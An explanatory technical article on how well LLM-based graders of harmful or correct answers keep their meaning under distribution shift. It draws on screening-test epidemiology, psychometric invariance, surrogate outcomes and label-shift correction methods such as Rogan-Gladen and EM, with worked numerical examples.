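# When a noisy automated measurement still predicts the true quantity after conditions change

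## Noisy measurements and the kinds of change they face

Many quantities are impractical to measure directly in every case, so people measure something easier and infer the quantity from it. A biopsy, for example, shows fairly reliably whether a man has prostate cancer, but no health system can biopsy everyone, so doctors run a blood test first and biopsy the men whose result crosses a threshold. The blood test is sometimes wrong. Epidemiologists have worked out in detail what one can still learn from such a test, and much of their theory also applies to a newer kind of measurement, in which a language model labels another model's answers as correct or incorrect, or as harmful or harmless.

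In both fields, problems can arise when somebody checks the measurement against the truth in one place and then relies on it in another, where the patients or the answers differ. Whether the measurement still predicts the truth there depends on what changed and on what the measurement is for.

### From a blood test to a model that grades

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through a study of 2,162 men who all had both a biopsy and a cheaper test, PSA density (the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland). The biopsy found clinically significant cancer in 499 men, and the PSA density test flagged 489 of them, a sensitivity of 98%. It cleared only 263 of the 1,663 men without such cancer, a specificity of 16%. Of the 1,889 men it flagged in all, 26% had the disease, which is the predictive value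 of a flag. Nearly doubling the threshold cut sensitivity to 72% and raised specificity to 57%, so the test missed more cancers but gave fewer false alarms.

Language models took on the same role because human grading is slow and expensive. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how researchers turned to automated graders as the volume of model evaluations grew. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that these graders are now the main way to evaluate safety at scale, and that researchers rarely test them on anything beyond agreement with humans on simple, static benchmarks.

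Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers from a chatbot and wants to know how many are harmful. The target, Y, is what one wants to know about a case. Here, Y = 1 if the answer is harmful and Y = 0 if it is not. The true rate, θ (theta), is the share of cases with Y = 1. A proxy is any measurement that stands in for the target and is easier to obtain. Here the proxy is a grader, an automated judge that is usually a language model with a fixed prompt. Many papers call it an LLM judge or an autograder. The grader outputs S = 1 to flag an answer and S = 0 to pass it. The measured rate, p, is the share of cases it flags, before any correction.

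To find out how far S departs from Y, somebody has to pay for reference labels, trusted labels that usually come from human experts (medicine's term is the gold standard). Cases with both a grader output and a reference label form the calibration set, and two quantities come out of it:

- sensitivity, q1 = P(S = 1 | Y = 1), the probability that the grader flags a case where the target is present;
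- specificity, q0 = P(S = 0 | Y = 0), the probability that it passes a case where the target is absent. One minus q0 is the false-positive rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same symbols, but its target is a correct answer, while the target in the example here is a harmful one. Swapping these labels only swaps q1 and q0. Treating the reference label as the truth is a riskier convention. Monaghan and colleagues assume, "for simplicity", that the biopsy was right about every man, and studies of graders generally make the same assumption about their human experts.

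Flags come from harmful answers that the grader catches and from harmless answers that it flags by mistake, so

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0).

Using Youden's J, defined as q1 + q0 − 1, we can write the equation as p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, a straight line that starts at the false-positive rate and has slope J. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0 the line is flat, and the measured rate carries no information about the true one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive this line for language-model graders and therefore recommend choosing graders by J. They note that a grader with negative J is systematically wrong and that reversing its labels would help.

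The predictive value of a flag is P(Y = 1 | S = 1), the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and it equals θ·q1/p. This formula includes θ, but the definition of sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that are flagged, does not.

### One grader at two true rates

This example uses a grader with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98, so J = 0.78. These figures are realistic for screening. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* gives 60–80% sensitivity and at least 98% specificity as the kind of performance needed to screen the general population for cancer. The grader scores 10,000 answers in a setting where 10% are harmful, and another 10,000 in a setting where 1% are.

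| | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Harmless answers | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Measured rate p | 9.8% | 2.78% |
| Predictive value of a flag | about 82% | about 29% |

The grader is the same in each column. Correct flags fall tenfold with the true rate, but the number of false flags hardly changes because there are almost as many harmless answers as before. False flags therefore now outnumber correct ones. The US Food and Drug Administration gave almost the same numbers in a November 2020 letter to laboratories about rapid COVID tests. Its hypothetical test had 98% specificity, and about 80% of its positive results were correct at 10% prevalence, compared with 30% at 1% (Oakes, 2020, *COVID antigen tests carry false positive risk*).

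In the left-hand column, the measured rate of 9.8% is close to the true rate of 10% only because 200 missed answers nearly cancel 180 false flags. Lee and colleagues' expression for the bias implies that the two kinds of error cancel exactly at a true rate of (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is about 9.1% for this grader. The measured rate is too low when the true rate is above that point and too high when it is below. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate is nearly three times the truth. Anyone who validated the grader by comparing totals in the 10% setting would have missed this error and thought the grader very accurate.

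Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is no better a guide. It rises from 96.2% to 97.8% as the true rate falls, even though the flags become much less trustworthy. A grader that passes everything would be 99% accurate when the true rate is 1%, but its J would be zero. Collot and colleagues report a real choice between two graders for safety violations, checked on 1,000 cases of which 83 were violations. The first had sensitivity 0.76 and specificity 0.85, and the second had 0.57 and 0.92. The second had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Neither is as good as the grader in the table.

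### Noise that averages out and error that does not

The share of flags in any finite sample scatters around p by chance. When the true rate is 1%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.16 percentage points with 10,000 answers and a tenth of that with a million. As the sample grows, the measured rate approaches 2.78%, which is 1.78 points above the true rate. This gap is systematic error, and collecting more answers does not reduce it.

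This holds even if each mistake is pure chance. If the grader flagged a harmless answer whenever a 50-sided die came up 1, it would still flag 2% of the harmless answers over a large sample. Only missed harmful answers offset these false flags, and the 1% setting has just 20 of those, too few to cancel them. Numerical scores can be less affected, since errors that are as often too high as too low cancel in an average.

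The same grader can also give different verdicts on the same case by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for their pair. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on easier comparisons would probably vary less. Voting reduces this noise. A majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But voting does not correct a consistent bias. In 21 of the 29 pairs, one of the two models chose the response it saw first in most runs, and more runs with the responses in the same order would not remove such a preference.

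Repeatability does not establish correctness, but it is a tempting substitute because checking it requires no reference labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that were almost perfectly consistent across runs (reliability above 0.95) but badly biased by position. Over pairs shown in both orders, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased grader. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a smaller case in which the more repeatable of two graders agreed less with human raters.

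One can usually find the cause of a systematic error by reading the mistakes. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had made 3 false negatives and 43 false positives. In all 43 false positives, the model had refused the request and then explained why it was dangerous or offered a safer alternative. The grader's false-positive rate therefore depends on how often the graded model refuses this way. The rate would presumably drop for a model with curter refusals, even if the grader stayed the same.

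### What can change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, also called distribution shift, as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and testing. For a grader, the comparison is between the calibration set and deployment, and the joint distribution covers the cases, the target and the grader's output. Storkey, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), sorts such differences into six types by their causes. For graded AI systems, it is more practical to ask what changed: the mix of cases, the true rate, the system that produces the answers, or the grader.

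A change in the mix of cases matters when the grader is better at some than at others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. Suppose a grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for violence and 0.50 for financial advice. If three quarters of the harmful answers concern violence and the rest concern financial advice, overall sensitivity is 0.80. If the proportions are reversed, it falls to 0.60, even though the grader treats each answer the same way as before.

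The true rate alone can change, as it does between the two columns of the table. Machine learning researchers call this prior probability shift, and it is almost unavoidable with calibration sets. Lee and colleagues point out that people build these sets in advance to study the grader's errors, whereas test data reflect realistic use. Collot and colleagues describe the ideal set as balanced between the two labels, so for a rare behaviour its true rate will be far from the one in deployment.

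The system being measured can also change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one grader, Gemma 4 31B, marked two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The grader's J was about the same for both models on mathematics, at 0.64 and 0.67. On biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. A calibration on either model's biology answers would have been badly wrong for the other's.

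Finally, the grader may change, through a new model version or a revised prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests both kinds of change, including a prompt revision that tells the grader to score more strictly. Such changes can affect results far more than run-to-run noise does. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, the share of submissions accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

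These changes often arrive together. A newly released model meets different questions from those in the developer's tests, answers them in a different style, and may misbehave at a different rate. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that shifts altering both the label frequencies and the relation between labels and inputs were impossible to solve at the time. The measured rate alone cannot show which change occurred. With the example grader, the measured rate falls from 9.8% to 2.78% when the true rate drops from 10% to 1%, but it would fall by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 10% and the grader's sensitivity fell from 0.80 to about 0.10.

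### Four uses of the same measurement

How much these changes matter depends on how the measurements are used. Tasche (2023) separates two tasks under dataset shift, predicting the label of each case and estimating how the labels are distributed in a new population. Graders are also routinely used to compare systems and to forecast what the same instrument will show later. These four tasks require different assumptions to hold.

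Judging a single case requires the predictive value in the current setting. In the example, a moderator who removes every flagged answer is right about 82% of the time at the higher true rate and about 29% of the time at the lower one. A predictive value from the calibration set is therefore safe to reuse only if the probability of harm given a flag has not changed, and that probability can change even if the grader's error rates stay constant.

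Estimating a true rate requires less accuracy from individual flags. Even if most flags are wrong, as in the 1% column, someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity for the present cases can use the linear relation between θ and p to recover the true rate of 1% from the flagged rate of 2.78%.

Two systems can be compared without knowing the error rates, as long as the rates are the same for both systems and J is above zero. The measured difference is then J times the true difference. In the example, a true gap of 9 points shows up as 7.02 points, which is too small but in the right direction. If the error rates differ, even the direction can be wrong. For example, if the writing style of the system with the 1% true rate causes 10% of its harmless answers to be falsely flagged, its measured rate becomes 10.7%, and it looks worse than the system that is harmful ten times as often.

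A grader's later readings can be forecast even if the grader is inaccurate. If it flagged 2.78% of last week's answers, and the system, the questions and the grader are all the same next week, the best forecast is 2.78% again, give or take about half a percentage point if each week's sample is 10,000 answers. The forecast is of the flagged rate, which includes the grader's mistakes. A forecast of how often an AI model will misbehave after release can be of this type if the same grader is used for both the prediction and the later check. Such a forecast could match the later check every week for a year while the true rate was 1% and everyone believed it was close to 3%.

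## What has to stay the same for the measurement to keep its meaning

Anyone who calibrates a grader on one set of answers and then uses it on another assumes that some relation between S and Y carries over. There are two candidates:

- Stable error rates: P(S | Y) is the same in the calibration set and in deployment. A harmful answer is as likely to draw a flag as before, and so is a harmless one.
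- A stable predictive relation: P(Y | S) is the same in both. A flagged answer is as likely to be harmful as before, and so is a passed one.

These are easy to confuse, because both hold when nothing changes. But if the true rate moves, an imperfect grader cannot satisfy both.

### Why an imperfect grader cannot satisfy both

For a flagged answer, Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) / P(Y = 0 | S = 1) = [θ / (1 − θ)] · [q1 / (1 − q0)].

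The first bracket is the odds of harm before anyone looks at the flag. The second is the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the error rates and is 0.80/0.02 = 40 for the previous section's example grader. Multiplying by 40 turns odds of 1 to 9 (a true rate of 10%) into 40 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 (a true rate of 1%) into 40 to 99. These odds correspond to the predictive values of 82% and 29% in the earlier table.

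If the error rates stay the same, so does the likelihood ratio, and any change in the true rate θ changes the odds that a flagged answer is harmful. The exception is a grader with a specificity of exactly 1, which never flags a harmless answer, so its flags are correct at any true rate. For passed answers, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q1)/q0, and the exception is a sensitivity of exactly 1. A change in the true rate therefore leaves both predictive values unchanged only if the grader gets every answer right or every answer wrong.

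Conversely, if the shares of harmful answers among flagged and passed answers stay fixed while the flag rate changes, sensitivity and specificity must change. At the 10% true rate, 800 of the 980 flagged answers are harmful (82%), as are 200 of the 9,020 passed ones (2.2%). Suppose both shares stay the same in a new setting where the grader flags 2.78% of answers. The true rate is then 0.816 × 2.78% + 0.022 × 97.22%, or about 4.4%. Sensitivity must have dropped from 80% to about 51%, and specificity must have risen from 98% to 99.5%.

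If error rates are stable, the same measured rate of 2.78% implies a true rate of 1%, so the choice of condition changes the answer more than fourfold. Published corrections for grader error assume different conditions. Lee and colleagues assume stable error rates for theirs, and they list others that need a stable predictive relation.

### Which way the causation runs

Which condition to expect depends on how the data are generated. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how common the cause is. A change in P(cause) is then no reason to expect a change in P(effect | cause). P(cause | effect) depends on both, so it usually changes when either does.

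Stable error rates are plausible when the true quantity causes what is measured, as a disease causes its symptoms. In a mild season fewer people have influenza, but those who do are about as likely to have a fever. So the sensitivity of fever as a sign of influenza stays about the same, while its predictive value falls. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. Their example is handwriting recognition, in which a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image, and software infers the digit from it. A change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed is the prior probability shift of the previous section, which many researchers now call label shift.

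Assuming a stable predictive relation is reasonable when the features cause the outcome. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers develop some disease, because smoking helps to cause it. If the share of smokers in the population falls from 50% to 10%, a smoker's risk is still 10%. But the sensitivity of smoking as a flag for the disease falls from 83% to 36%, because most cases now occur among non-smokers. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not.

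The idea has some empirical support. It predicts that extra unlabelled examples of X will not help a classifier if X causes Y, because they contain no information about P(Y | X), but can help if Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues found that results from three earlier studies matched this prediction, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes similar results for natural language processing. But the theory covers only one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause, and its independence assumption is most plausible for a natural mechanism that stays the same whatever inputs we give it. A language model's developers choose both the training and the test questions, so it is less clear that the assumption applies.

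### A grader and a human read the same answer

Lee and colleagues describe graded answers much as an epidemiologist describes patients. The dataset determines the true labels, and the grader errs at a fixed rate for each label. They justify the fixed rates by noting that evaluators use the same grader and prompt on the calibration and test sets.

The answer is a common cause of both labels, since the automated grader and the human expert each judge the finished answer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) accordingly treats the grader's score and the reference label as "parallel measurements of the response". A flag does not make an answer harmful, and harmfulness does not exist before the answer and produce it, as influenza produces a fever. The influenza comparison would fit better if the target were the model's intention to deceive.

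To see what this does to the error rates, write x for a complete answer together with its question. Let g(x) be the probability that the grader flags x, and h(x) the probability that the human expert labels it harmful. Neither sees the other's verdict, so we can take the two to be independent once x is given. The share of cases that are both harmful and flagged is then

P(S = 1, Y = 1) = Σ P(x)·h(x)·g(x),

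where the sum runs over all possible answers. The share that are harmful is θ = Σ P(x)·h(x). Sensitivity is the first quantity divided by the second, and because P(x)·h(x)/θ is just P(x | Y = 1), the result is

q1 = Σ P(x | Y = 1)·g(x).

Sensitivity is therefore the average of the grader's behaviour, g(x), over the harmful answers, and the false-positive rate, 1 − q0, is its average over the harmless ones. Freezing the grader and its prompt fixes g but not the weights P(x | Y = 1), which depend on what users ask and how the model replies, so the error rates can still change.

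An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A developer retrains a chatbot, and 90% of its blatantly harmful answers turn into refusals that explain the danger. Nothing else changes, and the grader treats each kind of answer as it did before.

| | Chance of a flag | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful answers | 95% | 750 | 75 |
| Subtly harmful answers | 35% | 250 | 250 |
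| Refusals that explain the danger | 11% | 900 | 1,575 |
| Other harmless answers | 1% | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| True rate | | 10% | 3.25% |
| Measured rate | | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Sensitivity | | 80% | 49% |
| Specificity | | 98% | 97.4% |
| Predictive value of a flag | | 82% | 38% |

Sensitivity falls because the harmful answers that remain are mostly subtle ones, which the grader was always bad at catching. Applying the old error rates to the new measured rate gives an estimated true rate of 2.7%, while the old predictive relation gives 5.5%. The true rate is 3.25%, so the first estimate is too low and the second is too high.

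The predictive value does not stay constant either, because it is the average of h(x) over the flagged answers and so depends on the mix. But h(x) and g(x) stay the same for each individual answer, which makes this covariate shift at the level of whole texts. That is hard to exploit because a chatbot rarely gives the same long answer twice, so the developer would have to predict h for new texts, which is the job the grader was meant to do.

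### The extra condition

A frozen grader's error rates stay the same only if harmful answers in deployment are, on average, as likely to be flagged as harmful answers in the calibration set, and the same is true of harmless answers.

One condition, called label shift, is that the proportion of harmful to harmless answers changes but the mix of answers within each group stays the same. A developer can create this condition by design. Suppose experts label a random sample of deployment traffic, and the calibration set keeps all the harmful answers but only a random tenth of the harmless ones. The share of harmful answers in the set is then much too high, but the error rates measured on it still apply to deployment. Error rates measured on harmful answers that researchers wrote by hand may not, because those answers may differ from the harmful ones in deployment.

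Error rates also stay the same when the mix of answers changes if the grader's chance of flagging an answer depends only on whether the answer is harmful. Real graders fall well short of this, as Fiedler's results on biology answers showed.

Lee and colleagues concede that an answer's length or style may also affect the grader. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, correcting within each group and then averaging. This requires error rates to be stable only within each group. It works for features, such as length, that can be observed in every deployed answer. But in the retraining example, the feature that matters is whether a harmful answer is blatant or subtle, and nobody knows that about an unlabelled answer.

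Label shift is also hard to justify when the target is a matter of degree. *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance*, a psychometric study of tests used to accept or reject people, considers a test that works identically in two groups with different average levels of the trait. The test's sensitivity is still higher in the group with more of the trait, and its specificity is higher in the group with less.

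Suppose the severity of answers follows a bell curve centred on the line between harmless and harmful. A grader measures severity with random error that has the same spread as severity, and flags every answer it scores above the line. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. If every answer becomes milder by one standard deviation, the share that are harmful falls from 50% to 16%, sensitivity falls to 68%, and specificity rises to 84%. Sensitivity falls because most of the answers still above the line are only just above it, where a small error is enough to make the grader miss them. If safety training makes all answers milder, it will therefore lower both the true rate of harmful answers and the grader's sensitivity.

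### Millsap's result in mental testing

Psychologists met the conflict between the two conditions decades ago, when they argued about whether admission and hiring tests are biased. They use two definitions, both given in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010). Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of the underlying trait have the same distribution of test scores, whichever group they belong to. Predictive invariance means that people with the same test score have the same distribution of some later outcome, such as college grades, whichever group they belong to. Stable error rates are measurement invariance with the target as the trait, and a stable predictive relation is predictive invariance with the target as the later outcome.

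Many researchers assumed that a test that measures a trait the same way in two groups would also predict an outcome the same way in both. Roger Millsap proved in the 1990s that this is generally false. His results concern the single-factor model, in which each score is a straight-line function of one trait plus random error. Olivera Aguilar explains that if the line and the spread of the errors are the same in both groups, the slope for predicting the outcome from the score can match only if the trait varies equally widely in both. Even then, if one group has a higher average on the trait, its prediction line sits higher, because scores contain random error and the best estimate of a person's trait therefore lies between their score and their group's average.

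*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) derives the size of the effect when the quantity to predict is the trait itself, which is the closest parallel to a grader. If the group averages on the trait differ by κ, and the score's reliability ω (its squared correlation with the trait) is the same in both groups, then two people with identical scores, one from each group, differ in their expected trait by κ(1 − ω). With κ at half a standard deviation and ω at 0.8, the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation. It disappears when the averages are equal or the score is perfectly reliable, as Bayes' rule implies for flags. Sočan also finds that professional guidance blurs the distinction. For instance, the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations' model for reviewing tests treats measurement invariance as enough for raw scores to have the same meaning across groups.

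Millsap's theorems assume continuous scores and linear relationships, so they don't apply directly to a grader that outputs only flags. They aren't needed there, because the same conflict follows from Bayes' rule in one step. They matter more for graders that give numerical scores.

Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, conclude that comparisons between observed measures cannot in general show whether a test is biased. The equivalent mistake with a grader is to have experts review only the flagged answers, find that fewer of them are harmful than last year, and decide that the grader has got worse. A fall in the true rate of harmful answers would by itself produce the same result. Unlike psychologists, reviewers of graders can pay for reference labels on passed answers too and compute the error rates directly, though only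 relative to the experts' own standard.

Real data need not satisfy either condition. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined SAT scores and first-year grades at 176 US colleges. In comparisons of Black and White students, they rejected measurement invariance for the mathematics test in 74.5% of the cohorts. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same underlying level. The lines predicting grades from test scores also differed between groups in many cohorts, but nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences lost significance once the analysis allowed for error in the scores. So part of the apparent predictive bias came from noise in the test, and part probably came from real differences in how the test measured the two groups.

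### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

Medicine and economics mostly rely on the stable predictive relation. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug extends life, so researchers use tumour size as a surrogate outcome they can measure sooner. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can validly replace the true outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it as a conditional independence. Among patients with the same surrogate value and the same characteristics before treatment, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict the outcome.

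Athey and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2019, add a second dataset. An experiment records the treatment and the surrogates but not the long-term outcome, and an older observational sample records the surrogates and the outcome but not the treatment. They use the older sample to estimate the expected outcome for each combination of surrogates and prior characteristics, which they call the surrogate index, and then compare the average index of treated and untreated people in the experiment. The method requires an unconfounded (for example, randomised) treatment, Prentice's criterion and comparability. Comparability means that the distribution of the outcome given the surrogates and prior characteristics is the same in both samples, and that every combination found in the experiment is also possible in the older sample. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that Prentice's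 criterion and comparability both assume that the same relation is invariant, the first between treatment and control and the second between past experiments and the present one.

For a grader, the treatment is a change of model, the surrogate is the grader's output, and the older sample is the calibration set. Prentice's criterion then requires that flagged answers have the same probability of being harmful whichever model wrote them. The retraining example fails this criterion, because the probability is 82% for one model and 38% for the other.

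The usual argument for the criterion is also much weaker here. A drug can plausibly extend life by shrinking the tumour, so that its whole effect passes through the surrogate. A new model changes how harmful the answers are, but not through the grader's flag. Athey and colleagues discuss a similar case in education, where teaching raises skills and skills raise wages, but researchers see only the results of a written and an oral exam. Skills would meet the criterion, but the exams may not, because they can miss skills that affect wages. The grader's flag is like an exam, and the full answer is like the skills. Using both exams leaves less bias than using one, which suggests recording several features of each answer, such as its length and the scores of other graders. These extra features help only to the extent that they capture what the first grader misses.

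Athey and colleagues also show that a surrogate can fail when the treatment changes in kind. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but a clickbait advertisement draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. Time spent on the website would help to expose the difference. (Clickbait is also a mild case of optimising for the measurement, which can break the relation altogether.)

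The predictive relation can still hold in practice. Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme at four California sites. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the relation between early and late outcomes at the other three. With six quarters of early data, their estimates were close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. They propose a library of surrogates that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme. A developer could similarly record which graders kept their predictive relation from one model release to the next, although a job-training programme probably changes less between sites than a chatbot does between releases.

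A library like this depends on someone eventually observing the outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that when the experiment doesn't record the outcome, their core assumptions have no testable implications. For an automated grader, this means that even a million unlabelled answers from deployment could not show that its scores had stopped predicting the true quantity.

A weaker condition is enough if one wants only a rate. Landesberg and Narayan need the calibrated predictions to be right on average in deployment, so errors on individual answers can cancel. They check this with a few fresh reference labels. In the retraining example, the old predictive relation fails even this condition, because it predicts a rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 3.25%. *Many Hands Make Light Work* loosens the assumptions differently, by relating average long-term outcomes to average short-term ones across many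 past experiments. This can work even when the relation at the level of individual cases varies between experiments. The method needs at least as many experiments as there are short-term measurements, and usually far more. For a developer, each released model would supply one data point.

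## Recovering a true rate when the grader's error rates hold

When a grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in deployment as in the calibration set, a developer can remove the effect of its mistakes from the measured rate. The measured rate is a straight-line function of the true rate,

p = (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The true rate is the measured rate minus the false-positive rate, all divided by Youden's J. The example grader has a false-positive rate of 2% and a J of 0.78. When it flags 2.78% of answers, subtracting 2% leaves 0.78%, and dividing that by 0.78 gives the true rate of 1%.

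Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health survey, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, 208 of 221 infected people had tested positive and 31 of 32 uninfected people had tested negative. With those error rates, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

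The formula can also return impossible values. If the error rates hold, the measured rate must lie between the false-positive rate (when nothing is harmful) and the sensitivity (when everything is). Suppose the example grader flagged only 1.5% of answers. The estimate would be −0.6%, either because of sampling error or because the error rates don't apply to these answers. Edwards and colleagues list validation data that do not transfer as one possible cause. Software often replaces negative estimates with zero, as Lee and colleagues' code does, so the raw value is worth checking first. A possible value is little evidence that the error rates hold, because the estimate can stay between 0% and 100% even after a large fall in sensitivity.

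### More than two labels

Many graders choose among several labels. Suppose one sorts answers into harmless, mildly harmful and severely harmful, and a calibration set shows how it treats each kind:

| True label | Graded harmless | Graded mild | Graded severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Mild | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Severe | 10% | 20% | 70% |

This is a confusion matrix. In deployment, the grader labels 89% of answers harmless, 7.9% mild and 3.1% severe. Each of these shares is a sum over the true labels. For severe, the equation is

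0.031 = 0.01·θ(harmless) + 0.10·θ(mild) + 0.70·θ(severe).

The other two labels give similar equations. Solving all three together, which amounts to inverting the matrix, gives true shares of 90%, 8% and 2%. The grader's estimate was nearly right for mild answers, but for severe answers it was one and a half times the true share.

Inversion fails if the grader gives two kinds of answer the same mix of labels. If this happened with mild and severe answers, a developer could not estimate their separate shares from any number of graded answers, but could still merge them and estimate the total share of harmful answers. For a grader with two labels, the equivalent failure occurs when J = 0.

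Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) brought this method to machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They learned after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. Their hypothetical example is a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in one week of January. If its sensitivity is 80%, its false-positive rate must be about 0.02% to produce the earlier 0.1% flag rate, so the pneumonia rate that week is about 6.2%.

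The correction requires three assumptions. Patients with a given diagnosis must look the same in both periods (label shift), the calibration data must include every diagnosis that occurs later, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, but the bound on the squared error grows as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible, so a poor classifier needs much more data.

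### Using probabilities instead of verdicts

Some graders give a probability of harm instead of a flag. Turning it into a flag discards information, because an answer with a 51% probability of being harmful then counts the same as one with 99%. Saerens and colleagues (2002) proposed a way to use the probabilities themselves, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe its steps:

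1. Start with the true rate in the calibration data as the estimate for deployment.
2. Adjust each deployed answer's probability for the current estimate. Multiply the probability of harm by the ratio of the estimated rate to the calibration rate, do the same for the probability of no harm, and rescale so that they add up to one.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all deployed answers. This average is the new estimate.
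4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the setting with a 10% true rate, answers the example grader flagged had an 82% probability of being harmful, and answers it passed had a 2.2% probability. In the new setting, the grader flags 2.78% of answers. If the estimate starts at 10%, the first round averages those two probabilities over the flagged and passed answers and gives 4.4%, the same answer a stable predictive relation would give. At a 4.4% rate, both flagged and passed answers are less likely to be harmful than at 10%, so the second round gives a lower estimate of 2.7%. The third gives 2.0%, and by about the fifteenth the estimate is 1.0%, the Rogan-Gladen answer.

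The repetition therefore gains nothing over the formula with plain flags, but it can gain a lot with detailed probabilities. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that the repetition's mean squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower than that of matrix inversion, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the difference to the information that inversion discards.

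But the probabilities must be right for the calibration data, meaning that about 30% of the answers given a 30% probability there must be harmful. Neural networks often produce probabilities that don't meet this requirement, and leaving them uncorrected can make the EM method worse than inversion. Alexandari and colleagues therefore first adjusted the probabilities using held-out data, and the method then beat inversion on handwritten digits, photographs and eye scans. They also proved that the quantity it maximises has no false peaks where the algorithm could get stuck. This evidence all comes from image classifiers, and a language model's stated confidence may be harder to correct.

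### How wide the interval is

In the HIV example, the specificity was estimated from 32 people, one of whom had a false positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% with no false positives and −1.0% with two. Any valid interval for the prevalence has to include this uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues use a variance formula that goes back to Rogan and Gladen. Let n be the number of graded answers in deployment, m1 the number of harmful answers in the calibration set and m0 the number of harmless ones. Then the variance of the estimate is approximately

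[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainties in the measured rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Grading more answers reduces only the first. For the HIV survey, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate, and about 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity.

The same thing happens when a kind of harm is rare. Suppose the example grader scores 10,000 answers, of which 1% are harmful, and the calibration set has 100 answers of each kind. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 4.5%. Grading a million answers would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all of the error comes from the specificity, which is estimated from the calibration set.

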